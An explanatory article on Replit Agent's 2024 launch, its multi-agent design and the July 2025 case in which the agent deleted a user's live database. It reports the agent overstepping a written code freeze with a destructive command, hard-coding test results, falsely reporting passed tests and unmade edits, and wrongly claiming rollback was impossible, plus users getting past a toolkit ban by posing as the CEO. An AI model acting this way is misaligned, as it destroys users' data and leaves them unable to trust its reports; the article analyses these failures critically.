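# Replit Agent: building and deploying whole apps from prompts

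## What did Replit launch in September 2024, and how was it received?

Replit Agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and publishes complete web applications from requests in ordinary language. Replit, an American software company, opened it to paying subscribers on 5 September 2024 and aimed it largely at people who do not program. It is an AI coding agent, which means a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files, running commands and reading the results. It may repeat this loop many times before it returns anything to the user, whereas a typical chatbot gives one answer to each request and leaves the rest of the work to the user.

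### Replit before the agent

Amjad Masad, Faris Masad and Haya Odeh founded Replit in 2016. It began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote in 2026. The site grew into a full programming environment, with an editor and a place to run the code in the same browser tab. Replit also added hosting, so that users could deploy, or publish, their apps by putting them on a server where other people could use them.

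Replit's first AI tools assisted people who were already writing code. Ghostwriter Chat, announced in 2023, generated code from text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In April 2024 Replit added an agent that offered fixes for faulty code, which the developer accepted or rejected. This was a much narrower job than that of the agent it launched in September. "They'll just jump in and present a fix," Amjad Masad, the chief executive, said of such agents in Semafor's *Replit launches new product in race for AI coding assistants*. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, the best-known tool of the period, completed lines of code as a programmer typed.

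Even when an AI assistant wrote flawless Python, the user still had to set up an environment to run it, install packages (other people's code that the program depends on), create and connect a database, and deploy the program. For a beginner, these steps can be harder than writing the code.

In an interview with Albergotti (2025), *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will change*, Masad said Replit had worked for seven or eight years on a platform that runs code, installs packages, manages databases and deploys with one click. Replit had built the platform for human users, and the agent let a language model operate it. In a TED talk in October 2023, Masad had described software that anyone could make by asking for it, and had doubted whether it would arrive within the decade.

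Masad then staked the company on it. He told Albergotti that he moved Replit's best people into an "Agent Task Force" and that layoffs and resignations cut the staff from 130 to about 65. Semafor's *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* dates the layoffs to May 2024, four months before the launch. Masad's later statements about the product are best read with that stake in mind.

### The launch and its terms

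Masad announced the agent on 5 September 2024 with a demonstration. According to the news site The Decoder, he asked for an app showing points of interest near him, and the agent built a working map of them. The user could then ask for changes in the same conversation. Deployment was automatic, with no server or database to set up by hand.

Replit offered the agent to Core and Teams subscribers at no extra cost in an "Early Access" program, and promised pricing details later in the year. The daily digest AI News noted that there was no waitlist. Core cost $25 a month and Teams $40, according to Flanders in *Replit launches a new AI coding assistant tool*. Core was cheaper with annual billing, at $180 a year, or $15 a month, according to *Mobile Apps to Order*, a later article on Replit's phone app.

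The subscription included a fixed amount of use each month. *Review of Replit Agent*, a third-party summary of the early-access terms, adds restrictions that the excited coverage mostly left out. Users who ran out could ask for more by posting publicly to Replit on X. The agent worked only in new projects started through it, not on existing programs, and it was best at first prototypes of web apps. In a post for Replit that collected examples of what early users had built, Matt Palmer told readers to treat it as "alpha" software, meaning a test version that still has serious faults. Some of the press called it a beta, which is a later, more stable stage, but Replit's more cautious label fits the restrictions better.

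Early users built small apps, often within minutes. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI and knew no Python, took 23 minutes to get a working app that rated the emotional tone of each paragraph of a text. The Decoder reported that Mollick stepped in only eight times. In under five minutes, Sully Omarr built a tool that sent a message over Slack, the workplace chat service, whenever a customer signed up or cancelled. Omarr had been paying Zapier, which connects online services, considerably more for much the same thing. Martin Bowling made a copy of the word game Wordle in just under three minutes. He then took less than ten to make a live website with a database where people could share prompts for language models. Palmer's post listed health dashboards and a map of campus parking.

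Most of these programs are small and serve one person or a handful. But they are working programs that store data and have a web address other people can visit. A code-completion tool could not give that to someone who can't program.

On 10 December 2024, Replit announced unlimited use of the agent and billing by checkpoint, according to a summary of the post by Plushcap (2024), a site that tracks company blogs. A checkpoint is a saved state of the project, which the agent makes automatically as it works. Replit's changelog entry *December 13, 2024* (2024) confirms that the usage limits had gone and adds that Core subscribers got more credit and a way to cap their spending. Each checkpoint cost $0.25. Replit later said it had designed this flat price for an early agent that mostly did short, simple tasks.

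People without a subscription had to wait until the following year to use the agent. Replit's changelog entry *February 7, 2025* (2025) announced that anyone could try it, with the first ten checkpoints, worth $2.50 at the going rate, free.

### How people received it

McKay's *Tell Replit's AI Agent Your App Idea* quotes Masad's statement to the press that "We've crossed a threshold". Masad also said that the agent was not about "AI replacing developers" and that it would open software creation to everyone. The following January, he told Albergotti that "we don't care about professional coders anymore". The two remarks are compatible, since the later one is about whom Replit sells to. Masad now had in mind the billion or so people who can use a spreadsheet.

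McKay likened the agent to an intern who could take in an idea and help to build it. On 11 September, Product Hunt's *A developer's best friend* (2024), a newsletter from a site where companies launch products and visitors vote on them, called it a "junior software intern". The wording is so close to McKay's that the two hardly count as separate judgements. The comparison was fair, perhaps in a way neither writer intended, because an intern's work also has to be checked. Masad conceded to Albergotti that the agent could easily "drift" from the task and that the user was "sort of babysitting it".

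Replit Agent drew strong praise. Flanders told readers to think of it as "Devin on steroids", a comparison to the coding agent that the startup Cognition had shown in March 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted that it was a "feel the AGI" moment, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A host read the remark to Masad in *Now Anyone Can Code*, a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Replit. Five months after his post, Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by describing what one wants to an AI, with little or no reading of the code. The term caught on, although Masad hates it, according to Platformer.

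People who reported on using the agent were less enthusiastic, though few were hostile. *Replit First Impressions* (2024), dated 6 September, praised how quickly one could generate and deploy an app, and called the agent great for small projects, or medium ones with a simple structure. Ansh Nanda, quoted by The Decoder, found that it spent longer reasoning than ordinary assistants and often gave beginners a better first result. But it could not write code for React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, or handle user logins. The lack of logins was the more serious problem, because an app without them cannot keep customers' records separate, which rules out a large share of what a business would want to build.

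Durner was the sharpest early critic, writing in *Replit's AI Agent* that the product was at the level of an "early tech demo". Mollick's app, which had taken 23 minutes to make, was down when Durner tried it. Commenters told Durner that they had used up their monthly allowance and couldn't finish their projects because Replit sold no top-ups. Another commenter said the agent could get stuck in a loop on its own mistakes. The December billing change dealt with the allowance, but the looping was harder to fix, and Masad was still talking about drift in January.

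*My Experience with Replit's New AI Coding Assistant*, an undated forum post by a subscriber, describes about twenty minutes of good work, after which the AI began reporting file updates it had not made. This is a single anonymous account, so it is weak evidence. But false reports of finished work do more harm to users who cannot read the code, because they have few other ways to check it.

It is unclear how far the enthusiasm spread beyond people who follow AI closely. On 11 September the agent received 588 upvotes and 28 comments on Product Hunt, according to the tracking site hunted.space. Two weeks earlier GPT Engineer, a rival that also built web apps from a chat, had received 747 upvotes and 276 comments there. Product Hunt votes are a poor measure of anything except launch-day interest, but these give no sign that Replit's launch was unusually popular. The September stories are nearly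 all about an app's first hour. When Albergotti asked in January whether anyone had made a commercially viable product with the agent, Masad said nothing had yet "gained tremendous traction".

### Was it the first?

Replit now describes the launch as a historical first. A post on its blog, *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company codebase* (McLachlan, 2026), called the product "the first generally available coding agent". Two weeks later, Replit (2026) made a narrower claim, calling it the first such agent "that enabled anyone to build software by describing it in their own words".

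A product is "generally available" when the company offers it as finished to any customer who wants it. This stage comes after the announcement, when the company first shows the product to the public, and after any early access, preview or beta, when some people can use it knowing it is unfinished.

The dates below come from the companies where possible: Cognition for Devin, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer is now generally available* (2024) for Amazon's coding assistant. The dates for GPT Engineer, which its makers renamed Lovable in late 2024, come from Product Hunt and hunted.space. The date for Bolt.new, which the company StackBlitz made for non-developers, comes from the investment research firm Sacra.

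| Product | First public launch or announcement | Limited access | Open launch or general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Engineer, later Lovable | 4 January 2024 | Beta with a waitlist, 28 August 2024 | 21 November 2024, as Lovable |
| Devin | 12 March 2024 | Selected companies and developers, by June 2024 | 10 December 2024 |
| Amazon Q Developer | November 2023, as part of Amazon Q | Preview from November 2023 | 30 April 2024 |
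| Replit Agent | 5 September 2024 | All paying subscribers, from the same day | Usage limits removed 10 December 2024 |
| Bolt.new | Early October 2024 | None known | Early October 2024 |

The broad version of the claim is wrong, because Amazon Q Developer, which included a software development agent, became generally available four months before Replit's launch. According to Amazon, a developer could ask for a new feature, and the agent would study the existing code, draw up a plan and make the changes across many files. It scored only 13.82% on SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source projects, though Amazon said this was the best score of any assistant on sale. It is debatable how fully the agent could run code and respond to the results, but Amazon called it an agent and sold it as a finished product.

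The narrower claim is closer to the truth, because Amazon's agent was for developers and Devin mostly was too. Devin also cost $500 a month when it opened, by Masad's account. GPT Engineer complicates the claim. Lovable says it intended the web version for non-technical users from the start, and that version was public eight months before Replit Agent. But it still had a waitlist a week before Replit's launch, and Lovable did not announce an "Agent Mode", in which the system plans and acts on its own, until July 2025. Amazon had also previewed a tool in April 2024 that let non-coders create apps from prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches Q AI assistant alongside an AI app generator* (2024).

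Even the narrower wording is wrong, because in September 2024 the agent was in early access with a monthly quota, and Replit itself called it alpha software. The training company GUVI dates the end of the beta to December 2024, which is consistent with the removal of the quotas on December 10. Cognition declared Devin generally available the same day. By then Bolt.new had been open for two months and Lovable for nearly three weeks.

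The evidence supports calling Replit Agent the first of these five products that a non-programmer could pay for, use the same day and get a deployed app from. People noticed this achievement at the time. AI News' *Replit Agent* (2024) ran under a headline about how everybody had beaten Devin to market. Masad's phrase in January, the "first at-scale working software agent", is better than the one his company uses now. But he weakened it by adding that it was the only one, even though Bolt.new had reached $20 million in annualized revenue within about eight weeks of its launch, by Sacra's figures.

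Replit Agent launched about a month before Bolt.new. The launches came so close together because any company could pay to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2024. Masad credited the model with a "huge unlock for the entire industry", and Sacra reports that Bolt.new relied heavily on it. Unlike most other companies, Replit already had the systems to run and host the code the model wrote. Masad called that a head start but told Albergotti that it was "not a durable moat".

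## How did the first version turn a request into a running app?

Replit already had the platform, but its engineers had to get a language model to operate it reliably. In *How Replit is Using AI to Help Develop the Next Billion Coders* (2024), an interview by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, Masad and Michele Catasta, Replit's president, said the agent had so far depended more on engineering than on data. That weakens McKay's claim that much of Replit's advantage comes from the data it gathers from millions of programmers.

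LangChain's *Transforming how users build software from scratch, to code, to application* is the fullest short account of the design. The page is partly an advertisement, because Replit built the agent on LangChain's LangGraph framework and its engineers used another LangChain product, LangSmith, to inspect the agent's runs. Talks by Replit's staff, who were also promoting a product, agree with the page on the main points.

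### From one agent to several

Replit began with a single agent that followed the ReAct ("reasoning and acting") pattern, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action and reasons again once it has the result. For example, it might decide that an app needs a certain package, try to install it, get an error about the version number, and install a different version.

In the talk *Lessons From Building Replit Agent*, Replit engineer Austin (2024) says that three engineers built the prototype. About 20 people were working on it soon after the company's leaders backed it. The team first tuned the agent for SWE-bench, which tests work on existing projects. The resulting agent was methodical but tedious to use for starting a new app. Each pass through its loop took 20 to 30 seconds and a new app might need five or ten files, so users waited six or seven minutes for anything that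 worked. Austin concluded that the team had been building what was easy to measure.

The single agent also made more mistakes as engineers gave it more tools, because at every turn the model had to pick one tool from the whole list and fill in its settings. Replit therefore divided the work among several agents, each a separate run of a model given only the instructions and tools for its part.

A manager agent oversaw the work and assigned tasks. Editor agents wrote and changed the code. A verifier agent checked the result and could use the app, take screenshots and run static checks, which look for mistakes in code without running it. In a talk summarized in ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready Multi-Agent Coding Assistant*, Catasta advised using no more than three or four agents, because engineers can lose control of a system with more.

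The verifier could also ask the user questions. The agent asked for feedback every few steps because an error-free start and a screenshot couldn't show whether the app was what the user wanted, and the original request often left that unclear. Most requests were only a few sentences long, and Catasta told Amplify Partners that companies pay product managers a lot to turn descriptions that vague into products.

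### Tools, and what came back from them

The agent had more than 30 tools, many of which took several arguments (settings). Models are usually connected to tools through function calling, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The developer describes each tool, the model replies with a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, and the developer's software carries out the call. Replit found this unreliable for its more complicated tools. Its engineers tried reordering and renaming the arguments to steer the model, then stopped using function calling.

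Replit had the model write each tool call as a line of code in a cut-down version of Python, such as `install_package(name="flask")` (an invented example). Replit's server checked whether the line named a real tool with acceptable arguments. If it did, the server ran the tool, and if not, the model tried again. Replit chose this format because the models were already good at writing code. According to ZenML, about 90% of calls were valid. That figure covers only the form of the calls, since a valid call can still edit the wrong file.

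This was a workaround for the models of 2024. Catasta (2025) said in a conference talk, *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, that Replit built its next version on the model providers' own tool calling, after the providers had worked hard to improve it.

Experienced programmers had to unlearn some habits to design the tools. Austin explained that an ordinary programming interface can have as many fields as its designer likes, and the field names matter only to human readers. But when a model uses the interface, each extra field makes a mistake more likely, and renaming a field can change what the model does.

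The agent had tools to install packages, create files and run commands. A web server runs until someone stops it, so an agent that builds websites has to keep the server running in the background while it does other work. Replit fed the model the server's output as it appeared, along with the warnings about undefined names that an editor shows a programmer. Austin's rule of thumb was that the agent could see anything the user could see. Screenshots showed problems that text didn't, such as a blank page that loaded without errors.

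When a tool failed, Replit passed the error message back to the model, which alone was often enough for it to make progress. The agent had no debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it. When a fault persisted, it added lines to print values, as many human programmers do. Every five steps it assessed its progress, and it could return to an earlier state and try another approach. As a last resort, it asked the user for help with errors it couldn't fix.

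### Models, prompts and memory

The first version relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replit had first tried to improve the agent's file editing through fine-tuning (training an existing model further on additional examples). LangChain reports that this brought no breakthrough and that the large gains came from switching to Sonnet. Replit used a small OpenAI model for minor tasks such as summarizing, and did fine-tune the models that searched a project for relevant files. Catasta chose models for accuracy first, cost second and speed last, reasoning that wrong results frustrate users most.

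Replit's prompts for its agents contained long instructions and worked examples, with tags marking each part's start and end. Replit also had a model rewrite what the user typed. Austin showed an example in which the user asked for a waitlist site for an Italian restaurant. The rewritten request added little beyond stating that the agent would use Flask, a Python toolkit for web apps. A user who wanted something else could object before the agent wrote any code.

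By November 2024 Replit had also cut the wait for a working app to under two minutes. In what it called rapid build mode, the model began by writing 10 or 15 files in one go, guided by templates. The files usually fitted together but had small faults, which the agent then fixed in its normal step-by-step loop.

On a long project, the history of files, commands and errors can outgrow what a model can read at once. Replit removed old material that no longer mattered and had a model summarize the history when one agent handed over to another. Once a step had succeeded, only a brief description of it remained. If the summary left out a detail, later steps didn't have it unless the agent read the file again.

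### One request, from prompt to published address

*Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (Harrison, 2024) walks through building a real to-do list app. Harrison wrote for Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. The walk-through shows what the user saw but not what passed between the agents, so any matching of a step to the manager, an editor or the verifier is illustrative.

The request was one sentence asking for a to-do app with a simple page for viewing tasks. The agent (presumably the manager) replied with a plan that listed the core features and might suggest extras. The user could change the plan and had to approve it before building began. *Exploring the Replit Agent*, a third-party post that repeats Replit's early instructions, advised users to describe the app as they would to a colleague and let the agent choose the technology.

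After approval, the agent set up a Postgres database, a common type that keeps data in tables. Neon advertised that it could supply one in about a second and said Replit's agents were creating thousands a day. The agent then wrote the code, which was presumably the editors' job. One part of the code defined the table of tasks, another used Flask to save and fetch them, and a third drew the page in the browser. The app was running within a minute or two.

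Next the agent asked the user to test the app, as the verifier was designed to do. Harrison advised adding a simple task to see whether it worked. Once the user confirmed that it did, the agent saved a checkpoint.

Harrison then asked for an optional due date on each task. The agent had to change the page and add a column to the database table, which meant changing the database's schema, or structure. It wrote a migration, a short script that makes such a change and can also reverse it. But Harrison says it took "a little prompting" to get the agent to use the migration tool, and someone who doesn't program would be unlikely to know to ask for one. That November, Masad conceded that database changes could cause errors that were hard for people without coding experience to recover from, according to Recall's *Behind the product* (2024), a machine-made summary of a podcast.

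Harrison's account ends before the app goes live. In another Neon tutorial, *Building a News App with Replit Agent* (Praison, 2024), the user publishes an app with a Postgres database by pressing a Deploy button. *Use Replit's AI Agent to build apps in minutes without code* (Ben's Bites, 2024) shows the steps after that, using a copy of the game Pong that needs no database. Before deployment, the app had only a temporary address, which stopped working after a few minutes without use. The user chose a type of hosting, accepted the default settings, picked a web address ending in replit.app and pressed Deploy again. A technical log appeared, which the tutorial said readers didn't need to understand, followed by a link to the live app.

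### Why long runs fail more often

The to-do app went smoothly partly because building it took few steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, 20 steps all succeed about 36% of the time, and 50 steps about 8% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, but the pattern matches what Replit saw. LangChain reports that the first few steps tended to go best, and Catasta said reliability falls off quickly at around 50 steps.

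The same calculation shows why it helps to interrupt the agent. Suppose someone checks the work after every five steps, catches any fault and sends the agent back to the last good state. Each block of five succeeds about 77% of the time, so completing all 20 steps takes about 26 steps on average. If nobody checks until the end and a failed run has to start over, the average is about 56 steps.

Real steps affect one another. An agent that reads an error message can often repair the damage, so the simple calculation is too pessimistic. But a bad early decision about how to store the data can spoil everything built on it, and users miss faults.

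At every major step, Replit automatically made a commit, a saved record of the project's files in the version-control program Git. These commits were the first form of the agent's checkpoints. A beginner could undo changes by clicking a button, while an experienced programmer could open the Git panel and work with the saved versions directly. Restoring a database to an earlier state is harder than restoring the code.

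Replit also used rollbacks to find where the agent was failing. Austin said the company couldn't tell from its usage figures whether a user had left frustrated or satisfied, and hardly anyone pressed the feedback button. People used rollback because it helped them immediately. Engineers logged each rollback and investigated the points users kept returning to.

### How much testing came before launch

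Before launch, Replit invited about 15 people to try the agent. LangChain describes them as "AI-first developers and influencers", so they can't have told Replit much about how the agent would serve people who had never programmed. The engineers studied traces, which record every prompt, reply and tool call in a run, to find where users got stuck. They could also reload a run at the step where it went wrong and replay it with a proposed fix.

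This is a good way to understand a failure that someone has already found, but it doesn't show much about how common failures are. According to ZenML, Catasta admitted that Replit launched "based on vibes" after heavy use inside the company. Austin used nearly the same phrase for the early routine, in which engineers made a change, played with the agent and kept the change if it felt better. He pointed out that a fault that occurs 5% of the time takes 20 runs to appear on average, and that each run took two or three minutes. Even then, by the arithmetic above, there is a 36% chance that the fault doesn't appear in any of the 20 runs.

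Some odd faults came to light after launch. Replit had barred the agent from using Next.js, a popular web toolkit, until the team was more confident in it. Users found they could get around the ban by telling the agent they were Replit's chief executive running a test. The agent also "corrected" calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o into calls to GPT-4, because GPT-4o had come out after the agent's own model was trained. Replit wrote tests for that fault and by November was building a larger collection.

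### "We don't strive for full autonomy"

Catasta told LangChain, "We don't strive for full autonomy," but the launch publicity gave a different impression. Masad had spoken of crossing a threshold, and Palmer, in *Introducing Replit Agent*, presented a system that could create and deploy an app from a few sentences within minutes. Early users found this accurate for small apps, but someone still had to approve the plan, test the result and say what was wrong with it.

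Catasta told Amplify Partners that this was deliberate. The agent had the tools to do more alone, he said, but Replit wanted users to stay engaged and learn from the process. A year later, however, in *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, he called autonomy the "North Star" that Replit had been chasing since the first version. Replit had relied on users to test their apps, but he said it quickly found that they didn't want to and gave too little feedback.

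Keeping the user involved was a sensible way to deal with accumulating errors, but it seems to have been at least partly a necessity. In *Building Replit Agent v2*, an on-stage conversation in 2025, Catasta recalled that the first version worked alone for "a couple of minutes at most". About one user in four was still editing the code by hand.

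## How did the agent come to delete a live database in July 2025?

By the summer of 2025, Replit was advertising itself as "The safest place for vibe coding". That July, Jason Lemkin used Replit's agent to try to build a web app for a database of business contacts. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software company founders, and he does not write code. He posted about the work on X almost every day, and most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from those posts and their screenshots.

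### Nine days of vibe coding

The project began on 10 July, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025). Two days later Lemkin wrote on his blog that he had built a prototype in a few hours and that deploying it was a "pure dopamine hit". He was already spending about 80% of his time clicking through the app to find faults.

On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had run up $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days, and that he mentioned another $200 or more for the previous day alone. He expected to spend $8,000 a month and said he wasn't even mad about it. His own figures work out at between $5,000 and $6,000 a month.

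The work had started to go wrong several days earlier. On 13 July, by Rebholz's account, Lemkin was fixing the same faults over and over. The agent had put made-up people into the app's database and overwritten the database without asking. By 16 July it had also admitted to filling in test results with fixed values instead of real data, which meant the tests would pass whether or not the app worked.

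Lemkin later said in a video that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. This was a separate fault from the deletion, though retellings often merge the two. The records that disappeared on 18 July described real executives and companies. The subject of Lemkin's eleven warnings "in ALL CAPS" is less clear. The Register quotes them straight after mentioning the fictional people, but SaaStr says in its own account that they were about the code freeze.

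A code freeze is a period when nobody may change the software. Lemkin put his freeze in replit.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. He wrote "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and told the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin announced on 18 July that the agent had deleted his database during the freeze. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, puts the event at 4:26 a.m. The agent had reported that its unit tests, small automatic checks on parts of a program, had passed. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as saying he caught the problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why.

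The agent replied that it had wiped live records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. It also falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Accounts agree that the data was restored but differ on who restored it. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. Fast Company, as quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit, and SFist (2025) wrote that Replit had confirmed the data was restored from a backup.

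Lemkin resumed work on the 19th. The next day he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and said the agent broke his latest freeze seconds later.

Masad responded publicly on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and writing that it "should never be possible". He said he had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July and promised him a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened. NDTV reported that the agent had deleted a "code base", but Masad's post, which NDTV also quoted, refers to data in the production database.

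The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as incident 1152. The entry's title says that the agent "reportedly" ran the destructive commands. This caution is appropriate because the entry collects press reports based mostly on Lemkin's posts.

The damage was smaller than the headlines implied. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes the project as a demo app that contained real data, and Tianzhou says it was not yet in commercial use. Heise also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says the deletion came after more than 100 hours of vibe coding, and he can't have lost all of that work because the rollback succeeded. Lemkin thought the deletion might have been much worse two to four weeks later, with paying customers.

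### One database and a written rule

Software companies normally build and test on a development database, separate from the production database that holds their users' live data. Replit's apps had one database for both, so any command the agent ran while testing acted on the live records. Replit acknowledged the shared database in its post announcing the separation, excerpted in PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations*. SaaStr's team had not realized the database was shared, and considers that partly their own fault.

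The freeze could not protect the data either, because Lemkin's rule was only text in the model's input, along with the rest of the conversation. It didn't remove any of the agent's tools or change what the database would accept. "A rule in a prompt is a request, not a lock," Tianzhou writes. This is right, though Tianzhou's company sells software that controls access to databases and so benefits from the conclusion. An enforced freeze would take away the agent's permission to write to the database, so the database would refuse the command even if the agent sent it.

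### What the command does

According to the agent's own text, it ran `npm run db:push`. This command tells npm, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, to run the script that the project has named `db:push`. Lemkin's script is not public, but it probably called `drizzle-kit push`, part of a popular database toolkit that Replit later used for its own publishing system.

According to Drizzle's documentation, the command reads the project's schema file, which describes the tables the app should have, and compares it with the structure of the actual database. It then changes the database to match the file.

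If the schema file describes a table of users that the database doesn't have, the command creates it. If the database has a table of executives that is missing from the file, the command deletes that table and all its rows to make the two match. Removing a column also deletes the data in it. When the file and the database already match, the data is left unchanged. Tianzhou's description of `db:push` as a wrapper around commands to drop and create tables therefore makes it sound more destructive than it normally is.

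As a safeguard, the tool also lets developers print the planned changes without applying them. An older version of Drizzle's option list includes "strict", which requires approval every time, and "force", which accepts all data-loss statements automatically. *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements* describes a developer's puzzlement at being asked to confirm deleting several tables. If Lemkin's agent got the same prompt, it must have answered yes or bypassed it with "force", but nobody has published a record of which it did.

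The agent wrote that it ran the command because the database "appeared empty", which leaves it unclear what deleted the records. If the database was empty, something earlier must have deleted them, perhaps another overwrite like the one on 13 July. If the records were still there and the agent's query missed them, perhaps because it looked in the wrong table, the command could have deleted them. The agent's account may also be wrong.

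Deciding between these would require the database's log, the script and the schema file as it stood that night. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit presumably had better records. Masad's statement that the agent "deleted data from the production database" is the best confirmation that the agent was responsible, but he did not name the command.

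Replit does not appear to have published the promised postmortem. The closest thing is its roughly 600-word post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which Plushcap (2025) dates to July. According to Plushcap's summary, the post mentions Lemkin's case and lists new safety features but does not explain how the deletion happened.

### Did the agent panic and lie?

The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model asked why it did something can reread the conversation and the commands it ran, but it has no dependable record of what led it to choose those commands, so it writes an explanation that fits. A reader commenting on the article made a similar point, that the model draws on the many excuses for failure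 in its training text.

Lemkin's questions also supplied part of the agent's answers. He asked whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed and added details. It wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", although the project was nine days old. When he asked it to rate the disaster, it gave a score of 95 out of 100. The same run of messages contained the false claim about rollback. The messages are therefore some evidence of which command the agent ran and which rule it broke, but very little evidence of why.

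It was mostly Lemkin who said the agent "lied", and he used the word for several different things. The agent reported that tests had passed when they hadn't. Whatever the cause, the false report harmed him because he couldn't read the code.

Missing information explains the agent's statement about rollback more simply than concealment does. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. The feature that included databases in rollbacks was only two months old, so the model is unlikely to have learned about it in training. The first version's trouble with GPT-4o had the same cause. Replit attributed the claim about rollback to "hallucination", the usual term for a model's confident false statements.

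Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's team, and complained that it was full of half-truths and left out the worst facts. Missing documentation wouldn't cause that. But leaving out the worst facts doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive, and there is no way to test whether it did in this case.

### Could Lemkin have checked?

The magazine The Stack was unsympathetic and suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual, since Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback would undo database changes as well as code edits. It called the affair a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup" and thought "production" a rather grand word for a hastily built pet project.

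Replit had already announced previews of old checkpoints and "time travel" on 16 May, and Neon had published an explanation of how they worked a few days later. Lemkin accepted part of the criticism and told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent if it said such a thing.

However, the guide said that a rollback affected the "entire development environment", so a user who thought he had lost production data might reasonably have doubted that a rollback would restore it. He had also asked the agent, which was the obvious thing for a non-programmer to do.

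Lemkin replied to the critics that a product for people who can't program has to enforce its limits. "You can't overwrite a production database," he wrote, and noted that Replit had annual revenue of more than $100 million and could afford better guardrails. His argument seems stronger than theirs. A professional developer would have known to separate the databases and test the backups, but Replit was selling to people who had never heard of either precaution. The critics' point is relevant to how quickly he could have recovered, but it doesn't excuse a design that let an ordinary testing session erase live data. Masad didn't try to defend that design.

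### What Replit changed

#### Separate databases

Masad said his team had worked through the weekend to begin separating the development and production databases. Replit started with a beta for new apps and promised to move existing ones over automatically. An app now connects to the development database while the user is building it and to the production database once it is published. Replit states that the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can read from a copy. This restriction would have prevented the deletion Masad described, even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

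The change took a while to reach everyone, and it confused some users. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, one person found that a database holding live data from real users was labelled as a development database. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, another user wanted the old arrangement back, and a reply suggested pointing the published app at the development database, which would undo the protection. Some copied apps continued to share a database with the original app until Replit shut down the last of those shared databases on 8 June 2026.

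Publishing can still carry a destructive change to the live database, because changes to the structure of the development database have to be copied to the production one. An experienced user complained in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* that Replit at first provided no good way to do this. Thom describes Replit's solution in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. When the user publishes, Replit runs an adapted version of drizzle-kit to compare the two structures and generate the changes, which it can test on a temporary copy of the production database.

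If the agent has deleted a table during development, publishing deletes it from the production database too. Renaming a column is also risky, because comparing the two databases may show it as one column removed and another added. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. The agent can no longer do this kind of damage alone, but the user who makes the final decision may not understand the warning.

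#### Plan Mode and access to documentation

Masad also promised a planning-only mode, which Replit later released as Plan Mode. In this mode, users can discuss ideas and outline tasks with the agent without it changing the code. This prevents a common accident, in which the agent edits the app when someone has only asked a question.

Tom's Hardware took the promise to mean that a code freeze would now hold. SaaStr was more doubtful, saying that the mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". The mode protects the project while the user stays in it, but once the user returns to Build mode, nothing enforces a written instruction to leave part of the app alone.

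Replit also made the agent better at consulting the company's documentation before answering. This should make another false statement about rollback less likely, but it won't prevent false test reports, because the documentation doesn't show whether a particular app works.

#### Snapshots of files and data

Snapshots limit the damage from a deletion, though they don't prevent one. The first version of the agent automatically saved the project's code. App History, released two months before Lemkin's accident, added the database to each checkpoint and was presumably how he recovered his data.

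*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how rollback works. Neon keeps a record of database changes, typically for up to seven days. When a user wants to see an earlier checkpoint, Neon opens a branch of the database from that moment. The branch shares the old data and stores only later changes, so Neon doesn't have to copy the whole database. Replit loads the matching code and the agent's memory from the same point. If the user decides to roll back, the branch replaces the current database.

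*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez (Replit, December 2025), describes a similar system for files. The system can copy a project's disk almost instantly, so an agent can experiment on the copy and discard it if the work goes badly.

Replit has since rewritten the software that isolates projects from one another. Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, reports that the company moved hundreds of millions of projects to small virtual machines, each with its own Linux kernel. This protects Replit and its other customers from a misbehaving agent, but it would not have saved Lemkin's records, because the agent reached them through a connection it was allowed to use. As Tianzhou points out, this kind of isolation cannot distinguish a destructive database command from a harmless one.

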